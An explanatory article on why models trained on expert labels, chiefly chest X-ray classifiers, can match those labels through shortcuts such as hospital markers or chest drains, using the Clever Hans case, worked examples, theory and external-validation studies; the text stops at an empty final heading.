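# Models that match expert labels through shortcuts, and what agreement with experts proves

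## What it means to match expert labels, and the case of the horse Clever Hans

Many AI models learn from cases that experts have already judged. A developer might collect a hundred thousand chest X-rays, pair each one with a radiologist's conclusion, and adjust the model until its outputs match those conclusions. Each conclusion is an expert label, which records the category the expert assigned to the case but not the reasons for it. The developer then tests the model on new cases and measures its agreement with the experts, which is how often or how well its outputs match their labels.

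Models sometimes match expert labels because they have learned what the experts know, which is what people tend to conclude when agreement is high. But a model can also reach the right label by using something no expert would give as a reason, such as a mark that one hospital prints on its films. How much agreement proves therefore depends on how the experts produced the labels and on what else in the data correlates with them.

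### From a radiologist's report to a label

ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, shows how an expert's judgment becomes training data. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) described the first version, which held 108,948 images and covered eight findings. The team soon extended it to 112,120 images and 14 findings. Having radiologists label that many images afresh was not feasible, so the team took the labels from reports that radiologists had already written during routine care.

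Software extracted the labels by searching each report for disease names, then using hand-written grammar rules to discard any finding that the radiologist had denied or only suspected. For instance, the rules treat all three findings in the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" as denied. The remaining findings became the image's labels, and images whose reports listed no disease were labeled "Normal".

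In one of the sample reports that Wang and colleagues print, the radiologist described a stable 2.2 cm nodule in the lower left lung, judged it a likely hamartoma (a benign growth), and noted that the lungs were clear "without infiltrate or effusion". The software reduced this report to two labels, Nodule and Infiltration. The labels left out the nodule's size, position, stability and likely benign diagnosis, and they included a finding that the radiologist had ruled out.

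The team checked its software on 2,435 reports from another collection, which human annotators had already coded. Overall, 90% of the software's labels were right, with 100% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and 66% for pneumonia. But both the software and the annotators worked from the text of the reports, so the check doesn't establish whether the X-rays show the findings.

Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, examined the X-rays in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*. He took 50 images from each class and checked only whether he could see the labeled finding, first under a generous rule and then under one closer to clinical practice. For cardiomegaly, he could confirm 70% of the labels under the generous rule and 52% under the stricter one. For emphysema, a lung disease, the figures were 14% and 10%, because the software had confused it with subcutaneous emphysema,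 which is air under the skin. Even under the generous rule, his figures were lower than the team's own in eight of the nine classes that can be compared, and equal in the ninth.

Oakden-Rayner's explanation is more troubling than the software errors, because it means that even flawless extraction would produce wrong labels. A radiology report is a message to another doctor, not an inventory of the image. A radiologist who writes only that nothing has changed since last time leaves out every finding that both doctors already know about. Oakden-Rayner acknowledges the limits of his review: he was the only reader, the public images had lost so many grey levels that he often could not see behind the heart, and the original radiologists may have known things he did not, such as that the patient had a fever. If a fever tipped the radiologist towards "pneumonia", part of the expert's evidence was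 never in the image, and no model could learn it from there.

Later datasets have the same problem. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) distinguishes labels based on reports, which one radiologist assigned without seeing any X-ray, from labels based on the X-rays, which were decided by a majority vote of five radiologists. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a report from a Boston hospital in which the radiologist found nothing "to suggest pneumonia" but the software assigned the label Pneumonia. They also asked two radiologists to review a sample of labels from two of the large public collections, and the radiologists disagreed with a substantial share of them. Much research on chest X-rays still relies on these collections.

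Asking experts for labels directly helps, but the labels still leave out the experts' reasons. At Stanford, radiologists marked limb X-rays "normal" or "abnormal" as they reported them. By Oakden-Rayner's rereading, they had marked 92% of fractures "abnormal" but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. Many of the radiologists had apparently taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age, but the dataset included only their labels, not the standard they had used.

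Some medical datasets take their labels from a biopsy or a laboratory test rather than from an expert's judgment. A model can use shortcuts to match those labels too, but matching a test result is not the same as agreeing with an expert.

### How researchers measure agreement

The usual check is an internal test, which uses unseen cases from the same sources as the training data. With 1,000 X-rays from one hospital, a team might train on 700, use 100 to tune the model and hold back 200 for the test. If the model matches the label on 180 of those 200, its accuracy is 90%. Wang and colleagues split their images at random in the same proportions. An external test uses cases from sources that supplied no training data. The difference matters because a random split puts every quirk of the source, including errors in the labels, into both the training and the test cases. If a model has learned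 to repeat the software's mistakes, an internal test counts those mistakes as correct.

Accuracy also depends on where the developer sets the cut-off between "yes" and "no". The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two patients with pneumonia scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has pneumonia with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with pneumonia has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The best model in the 2017 study reached 0.81 for cardiomegaly and 0.63 for pneumonia.

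Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Where a disease is rare, two readers who both say "no" most of the time will agree often without any skill. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a model each call 20 of 100 X-rays positive, and 15 of these positives are the same X-rays. They also agree on 75 negatives, so their observed agreement is 0.90. By chance alone, they would both say "yes" on 0.2 × 0.2 of the cases and both say "no" on 0.8 × 0.8, for a total of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance (0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22) divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (1 − 0.68 = 0.32), or about 0.69. A model that always answered "no" would agree with this expert 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

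### Shortcuts and captured knowledge

All of these measures compare the model's answers with the experts'. None of them depends on how the model reached its answers, which it can do in two quite different ways.

A model has captured expert knowledge if it relies on the same evidence as the experts and its answers change with that evidence as theirs would. If the heart in an X-ray were smaller, both the radiologist and the model would withdraw the label "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not evidence of the condition the label names. Shortcuts often arise through a confounder, a variable linked to both the input and the label. If one hospital has sicker patients and also prints its own marker on its X-rays, the marker predicts disease.

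Doctors treat pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by putting a drain into the chest. Oakden-Rayner found drains in 80% of the ChestX-ray14 images with that label, often with no other visible sign of the condition. If we assume for simplicity that no other patient has a drain, a model that detected only drains would rank 80% of the positive cases above every negative case and tie on the remaining 20%. Counting a tie as half, its AUC would be 0.90. The best real model of 2017 scored 0.79. The shortcut could therefore score higher while being useless for the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) warns that an overall AUC can hide this kind of poor performance in a subgroup.

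The drain is in the picture because a doctor had already made the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the drain is copying the doctor's answer. The best-known precedent for this is the horse Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching a horse named Hans in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten, for 9/10. He also appeared to count the people present, spell words from a table of letters and know the calendar. Von Osten charged no fee, and Hans answered other people even when his master was away, which won over some sceptics. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the psychologist's account of how he solved the case, reports that experienced educators put the horse at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

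In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to determine whether anyone was signalling to the horse on purpose. One watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand, and they saw no signals. In their report they ruled out tricks, as well as unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", and recommended a proper investigation. Many people wrongly took the report to say that Hans could think.

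One of its own tests had contained a hint. A man gave Hans a number while von Osten was out of the yard. Von Osten then came back and, without knowing the number, asked Hans to use it in a sum. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. Some of the bystanders knew the number, and Pfungst later thought Hans might have been responding to one of them, though he would not commit himself.

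Pfungst, Stumpf and a colleague began their experiments that October. They gave Hans the same kinds of problem when the questioner knew the answer and when the questioner did not. To keep the answer from the questioner, they held up numeral cards that only Hans could see. For sums, two men each whispered one number into his ear, so that only Hans heard both. They alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or stubborn horse. Later they fitted Hans with large blinders and compared his answers when he could and could not see the questioner.

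| Test | Correct with the cue available | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals on cards (questioner knew / did not know) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word (knew / did not know) | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Sums (knew / did not know) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Large blinders (questioner seen / not seen) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

In the blinder tests, von Osten at first allowed only small blinders, and Hans strained so hard to see around them that in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he could see past them. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those trials. Anyone who counted them as "not seen", as von Osten did, would have wrongly concluded that the horse did not need his eyes.

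Hans was watching for tiny movements that his questioners didn't know they were making. After asking a question, they bent forward slightly to look at his foot, and he began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. In laboratory tests on people, Pfungst found that such movements seldom reached a millimetre.

Pfungst then controlled the tapping himself through his posture. When he bent forward without asking anything, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20 taps, and Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14 times. Hans also tapped faster for large numbers, which admirers had taken as a sign of intelligence, but he did this because the questioner leaned further forward when expecting a long count.

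Hans illustrates the difference between a shortcut and captured knowledge. If he had known arithmetic, he would have done as well when the questioner didn't know the answer, and his answer would have changed when the sum did. Neither happened. His cue came from people who knew the answer, and usually only from the questioner. When about twenty spectators knew the solutions to 21 problems but the questioner did not, Hans got two right. His success with strangers, which had seemed the best evidence of his ability, proved little because strangers who knew the answer moved much as von Osten did. No one had to cheat for this to happen. Stumpf attributed it to von Osten's years of rewarding correct answers with bread and carrots, from which the horse had learned whatever earned the reward.

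Machine-learning researchers adopted the name more than a century later. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) traces the analogy to a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, which popularised the phrase "Clever Hans predictors" for models whose correct answers come from a shortcut. Others may have used the analogy earlier. Researchers have been slower to adopt Pfungst's practice of testing for the cue. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues) reviewed papers published between 2010 and 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

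## Theory: why labels alone do not teach a model the experts' reasons

A model learns by adjusting numbers called weights. It gives each training case a score, and a formula called the loss turns the score and the expert label into a penalty. The penalty is small when the score points firmly towards the label and large when it points the other way. An optimiser, usually some form of gradient descent, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times. The aim is to make the average penalty as small as possible:

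average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(score for case i, label of case i)

This formula uses only the score and the label, with no term for the radiologist's reasons or for how the model arrived at its score. Two models that give the same scores to the same cases have the same loss, even if one measures the heart and the other detects a marker in the corner of the film. Pathak and colleagues write in symbols that if a feature z correlates with the label, a function of z alone may minimise the loss. An internal test can't detect this, because its cases contain the same correlations.

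### A worked example with two features

Suppose half of the cases have the label "disease" and half "no disease". The feature that experts look for agrees with the label in only 90% of cases, because some labels are wrong and some images lack the evidence. A cue, such as a hospital's marker, agrees with the label in 95% of cases. Among cases with the same label, the feature and the cue are independent.

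Take a simple model that counts each feature as +1 for "disease" and −1 for "no disease", multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. Under the standard loss for yes/no labels, the best weight for each feature is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

- experts' feature: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20
- cue: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

| Experts' feature | Cue | Share of cases | Model's probability of disease |
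|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Disease | 43% | 99.4% |
| No disease | Disease | 7% | 68% |
| Disease | No disease | 7% | 32% |
| No disease | No disease | 43% | 0.6% |

Whenever the two features conflict, the model follows the cue. The experts' feature makes the model more or less confident but never changes its answer, so the model is right as often as the cue is, 95% of the time. In a clinic where the cue appears at random, accuracy drops to 50%, even though the experts' feature was available throughout and is right 90% of the time. The AUC drops less, from 0.99 to 0.70, because the experts' feature still affects how the model ranks patients who have the same cue.

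Training worked as intended here. The average loss would be 0.325 for a model that used only the experts' feature, 0.199 for one that used only the cue, and 0.119 for one that used both. A developer who wanted the model to rely only on the experts' evidence would have to accept nearly three times the loss and a worse score on the internal test. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label during training, beyond what the proper feature provides, but adds none once the model is in use. The cue fits this definition.

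Suppose we change the example so that the cue and the experts' feature match in every training case, and both agree with the label 95% of the time. Then only the sum of the two weights affects the score, so a model with a weight of 2.94 on the experts' feature and 0 on the cue fits exactly as well as one with the weights reversed. The first model uses the experts' feature and the second uses only the cue as a shortcut, but no number of additional cases like these could distinguish them.

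### Different rules with the same score

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a general account of the problem on this kind of ambiguity. Only some of the rules a model might learn fit the training data, and fewer also pass an internal test. The rules that pass include the intended one, but also shortcuts that fail when the data change in some systematic way. Which of these a model learns depends on its architecture, training data, loss and optimiser.

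They demonstrated this with 4,000 computer-made images, each showing either a star or a moon, so the labels were correct by construction. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules would sort the training images: the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A fully connected network, which has separate weights for every position in the image, scored 100% in training. When the team placed the objects at random, the network scored 51.0%, close to guessing.

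A convolutional network scored 100% on both sets. It could not use the position rule because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. But this result doesn't prove that it learned shape. The test varied only position, so a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on an internal test. They tested for this by training the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. If the resulting models score equally well on the internal test but differently on a harder one, the labels didn't determine the behaviour that the harder test measures.

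Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs labeled by crowd workers. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease, trained on labels from human graders, also differed more in AUC on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

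Their language experiment is the most relevant to agreement with human judgment. People had rated how similar pairs of sentences were, and the team trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to reproduce the ratings. Every version's scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They compared these preferences with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. A version's agreement with the human ratings was only weakly related to its reliance on the stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.21).

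D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from the situation in the first worked example, where the best possible score requires using the cue. If several models tie, a developer can add another test and choose a model that passes, without reducing agreement with the experts. But if the cue improves the score, removing it reduces agreement, so a developer who selects models by agreement will keep it.

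### Why training favours features that are easy to learn

Networks also rely on shortcuts when a better feature is available and would lower the loss. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, created artificial cases with 50 features. One was simple because it needed only a single cut-off to separate the two classes, but it predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 could predict the label perfectly, but a model needed several cut-offs to use it because the classes alternated in seven bands along its range.

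The networks reached about 95% on the internal test. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, but scrambling all 49 perfect features instead made no difference. The networks could have learned those features, since networks of the same sizes reached 100% with the same amount of data once the researchers removed the simple one. Neither tripling the networks' width nor searching extensively over training settings helped.

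The same team repeated the experiment with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. These extreme, artificial datasets don't show how often real medical images contain such a strong contrast between easy and hard features.

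LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, explain how the easy feature comes to dominate. They analysed a small network trained on labels that depend on whether two yes/no inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn the combination. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small share of cases.

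The cue is useful from the first step, and its weight grows exponentially. Soon the network classifies almost every case correctly by a wide margin, so those cases produce almost no further correction. The network still relies only weakly on the true signal, and the few exceptions, where the cue is wrong, provide too little correction to change that. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the true signal if the cue were absent.

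When exceptions made up a fixed and sufficiently large share of the data, the simulated networks learned the true signal later in training. They also kept the cue, in a separate group of neurons. In a simplified version of the theory, the cue's contribution to the score first settles at the logarithm of its odds of being right. For a cue that is right 95% of the time, this is ln 19, the same weight as in the worked example. The true signal then grows more slowly when exceptions are rarer. According to the theory's formula, it grows about a third as fast with 1% exceptions as with 5%. The network may therefore never reach the better rule if training stops early.

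Other results from 2026 also show that common features have an advantage. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a cue that is both frequent and strong dominates a model's early output. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks and found that features shared by most of the training cases were learned faster and had more influence on the finished model. In their experiments on image datasets, networks likewise picked up the shortcuts more readily than the intended features, even though the shortcuts predicted the labels less well.

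The optimiser also affects which cues a network relies on. In an experiment from *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on a simple cue, while the same network trained with Adam, a popular alternative, made more use of the intended features and scored higher on the test. Adam does not always prevent shortcuts, though, since Geirhos and colleagues used it to train the network that learned the positions of the stars and moons.

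### Whether more data or larger models solve the problem

More data can solve the problem if the evidence in the input is enough to determine the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear models where the label depends only on the proper feature and random noise, and the cue merely correlates with that feature. Given many more cases than input variables, a model with no extra constraints learns to ignore the cue.

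Developers usually add a constraint, a penalty on large weights called regularisation, because it improves performance on new cases. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, under certain conditions, the penalty that gives the best internal test result also leaves the model relying on the cue. They also showed that a simplified kind of neural network with far more parameters than training cases behaves as if it had such a penalty even when the developer adds none. By their formula, this built-in penalty shrinks as the number of training cases grows relative to the number of inputs, but making the model larger doesn't remove it.

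More data often won't teach a model the experts' reasons, because experts use evidence that isn't in the image, such as a patient's fever. A cue in the image that correlates with the missing evidence therefore improves the prediction. D'Amour and colleagues make the same argument about the ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. The doctor may have relied on information that the photograph lacks, so the model that agrees best with the labels has to use the ink. Training on more photographs from the same clinics would only give the model a more precise estimate of the ink's predictive value.

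Developers of large models don't draw all their data from the same few clinics, and this can weaken shortcuts because most accidental correlations are local. A marker that goes with disease in one hospital will mean nothing in the next. In the worked example, if just over 11% of the training cases came from places where the cue was uninformative, the cue's overall agreement with the label would fall below 90%, and the model would follow the experts' feature whenever the two conflicted. Larger models trained on more data have also proved more robust. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger classifier that had first trained on about 300 million images, and it scored 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, against 19.7% for the smaller one. But copies of the larger classifier still varied about nine times as much on those photographs as on the internal test.

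That 11% figure assumes the model has no information about where a case came from. If the image reveals its source, the best strategy is to use the cue where it works and the experts' feature elsewhere, which preserves the shortcut. Pooling data from several hospitals can even create a new cue, because disease rates differ between them.

Training models on many different examples of misleading correlations has had mixed results. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that this training helped two models that process both images and text handle unfamiliar kinds of misleading correlation. But their accuracy on ordinary images fell, possibly because shortcuts had been helping them there.

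Longer reasoning isn't a reliable remedy either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked language models to predict students' actual grades from facts about their lives. Without solved examples to learn from, some models, including Claude Opus 4, became less accurate as they reasoned longer, while Qwen3-32B improved. Where accuracy fell, predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep, activity and stress as reasoning lengthened. The models hadn't been trained on the grades, so the experiment doesn't test learning from labels, but it shows that extra reasoning can shift a model towards worse evidence.

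Varied training data helps least when a cue has the same cause everywhere. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many shortcuts reflect natural relationships, such as cows standing on grass, which persist however many photographs a developer collects. Traces of experts' decisions, such as the chest drain, persist in the same way. X-rays from many more hospitals would contain the same correlation between the drain and the pneumothorax label. To weaken it, a developer would need many more images of patients with an untreated pneumothorax, or with a drain still in place after the lung had recovered.

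## Tests on images from other hospitals

Most accidental correlations are local, so developers can expose many shortcuts with an external test. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the first large tests of this kind, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the NIH Clinical Center (the ChestX-ray14 images), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a patient care network in Indiana.

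At all three, the pneumonia labels came from radiologists' written reports. Software extracted the labels at NIH, and people did so in Indiana. For Mount Sinai, the team labeled 405 reports by hand and used them to train software to label the rest. This software applied the pneumonia label more liberally, including when a radiologist raised pneumonia only as a possibility. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays also came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The team thought these two differences could explain why 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

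The team trained the same type of network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, then measured the AUC on images held back from training:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons between an internal and an external test. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse on the other hospital's images, and the network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on its internal test but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The two single-hospital networks also scored slightly lower on the Indiana images than on their own hospital's, but only 39 of the Indiana images had the pneumonia label, too few to detect a modest fall reliably.

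The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when the team tested each set separately. Networks trained at one hospital did about as well on that hospital's images. Pooling hardly improved the detection of pneumonia at either hospital, so the higher score on the combined test must have come from comparing patients across hospitals.

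### Why ranking by hospital gives a high AUC

Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. The combined test had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the prevalences above, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images would have the pneumonia label. If we treat a high score as a "yes", then:

- true positive rate = 2,869 / (2,869 + 265) ≈ 0.915
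- false positive rate = 5,519 / (5,519 + 21,797) ≈ 0.202

In 73% of the pairs that the AUC counts, the positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, so the model ranks them correctly. In 2% it is the other way round, and the model is wrong. In the remaining 25%, both images come from the same hospital and tie, for half credit. The total simplifies to:

AUC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.915 − 0.202) / 2 ≈ 0.857

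Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for such a model. Their other results imply that nearly 36% of the Mount Sinai test images were positive. That share is slightly higher than in the whole collection, which accounts for the difference.

The same pairs also explain the 0.931. Suppose a model always ranked Mount Sinai images above NIH images, but ranked patients within each hospital as well as the real network did. Instead of getting half credit for pairs from the same hospital, it would score 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, and its overall AUC would be about 0.93. The real network's score is therefore what we would expect from a mediocre pneumonia detector that could also tell which hospital each image came from.

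Knowing the hospital improves the prediction because patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have the pneumonia label. But it doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which patients have pneumonia, since they are all at the same hospital. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the combined test, 55% at Mount Sinai alone and 77% at NIH alone.

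Networks can identify the hospital an image came from almost perfectly. One that the team trained to do this was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but covering these tokens would not have stopped it from identifying the hospital. When the team divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were individually sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

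Using data from a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward images had the pneumonia label, against 32.8% in the emergency department. For *SpurBreast* (2025), Won, De Neve and colleagues deliberately built a scanner shortcut into a set of breast MRI scans from one university hospital. All the patients had cancer confirmed by biopsy, and each image's label recorded whether it showed part of the tumour. The team chose tumour images only from scanners of one magnetic strength and tumour-free images only from scanners of another. Two networks reached 99% accuracy on unseen images with the same correlation, but only 52% and 55% on images without it.

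### Changing only the prevalence

Hospitals differ in many ways, so the fall in Indiana doesn't by itself show that the network had relied on prevalence. Zech and colleagues therefore built five sets of 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUC | External AUC (Indiana) |
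|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict it, and the internal and external results were nearly equal. The internal AUC rose as the difference in prevalence grew, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. In the two most skewed sets, ranking images by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76.

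The evidence that skewed training made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. There were so few cases there that the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, with 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest result (0.641) and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network. In the original comparison, the score of the network trained on both hospitals fell the most from the internal test to Indiana, but it was still the highest score there. A large fall shows that the internal test overstated a model's ability, but the model may still be the best one available.

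### Detectors of COVID-19

COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of the same problem. Early in the pandemic, many teams trained them on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who investigated these detectors, calls this worst-case confounding (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021). A model can get every case right by recognising the source, and methods that correct for weaker correlations between source and diagnosis don't work when the correlation is perfect.

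DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated the detectors using two datasets in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). One dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, taken from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, with the NIH images as negatives. The other came from one region of Spain and contained 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from an earlier collection from one hospital. The labels for the Spanish positives came from laboratory tests rather than radiologists, so the study is mainly evidence about shortcuts, not about agreement with experts.

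The detectors trained on the first dataset scored highly on the internal test but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. The team had expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer misleading correlations because its images came from one region. But detectors trained on it also scored well on their internal test and poorly on the first dataset. Simpler networks did no better. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models and found that architecture had little effect.

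A difference in what counted as "positive" could also have caused the fall in performance. X-rays in scientific papers usually show visible disease, while a patient with a positive laboratory test may have clear lungs. Even a detector that had learned the real signs of COVID-19 would miss such patients. The team tested this explanation by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap in performance remained.

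The team then tried to identify the cues. Saliency maps, which have their own limits, highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the letters that mark left and right, the image edges and the patient's shoulders. The team swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Adding the marker from the positive image to the negative one multiplied the detector's odds of COVID-19 by about a million, far more than a random patch typically did. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

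The detectors may also have used some real evidence. The team trained another network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and it changed the opacity of the lungs as well as the markers and borders. The detectors usually classified the altered images as positive, but this doesn't show how much each change contributed.

DeGrave and Janizek advised that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed how much this can matter by training one model on COVIDx, a public collection, and another on a similar number of images from Henry Ford Health. The Henry Ford positives and negatives came from the same hospitals during the same months, with labels from PCR tests. The COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 internally but only 0.57 to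 0.61 on three external datasets. The Henry Ford model scored 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 externally, so a developer who chose by the internal test would have picked the model that did worse on external data.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to detect two of the shortcuts, sharpness and contrast, before training a diagnostic model. They took normal X-rays from Boston, altered the sharpness of half of them, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. The network was not trained to recognize disease, yet its scores separated positive from negative images in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84. A similar network for contrast reached 0.81. On the Henry Ford images, both networks performed close to chance.

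### What a fall leaves open

A drop in performance on an external test shows that something the model relied on, or something about the labels, differs between the hospitals. It doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The new hospital may have patients with milder disease, for example, or its radiologists may apply a different standard. A network that had learned NIH's stricter standard for pneumonia would still have disagreed with many of the labels at Mount Sinai. DeGrave and colleagues could test this explanation because the Spanish collection included radiologists' findings, a second set of labels that few external tests have.

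Differences in labeling can also raise the external result. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on the NIH images and their report-based labels, then tested it on images from other hospitals, labeled by the consensus of several radiologists. At Stanford, the average AUC was 0.824, against 0.857 at NIH for the same eight findings. At two hospitals in Hanoi it was 0.893, against 0.829 at NIH for the ten findings that could be compared. The team thinks the Hanoi labels were more accurate. If so, better labels could raise the AUC enough to hide a drop caused by the loss of a shortcut.

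The choice of test cases can also affect scores. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition to classify chest X-rays, every method in one task scored higher on external NIH images than on the internal test. But there were only 79 external images, and the organisers had found them by searching reports for likely cases of rare findings, which radiologists then confirmed. The organisers warned against treating the result as evidence that the models generalise.

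Sometimes a model still ranks patients well at a new hospital, but its cut-off no longer works. At Stanford, the network from Chapagai and colleagues ranked patients well for edema (fluid in the lungs), with an AUC above 0.82. But with the cut-off chosen at NIH, it detected only 0.8% of edema cases, compared with 42.4% at NIH. It therefore agreed with the radiologists on almost none of the positive cases, though a new cut-off might restore much of that agreement without changing what the model had learned.

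### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

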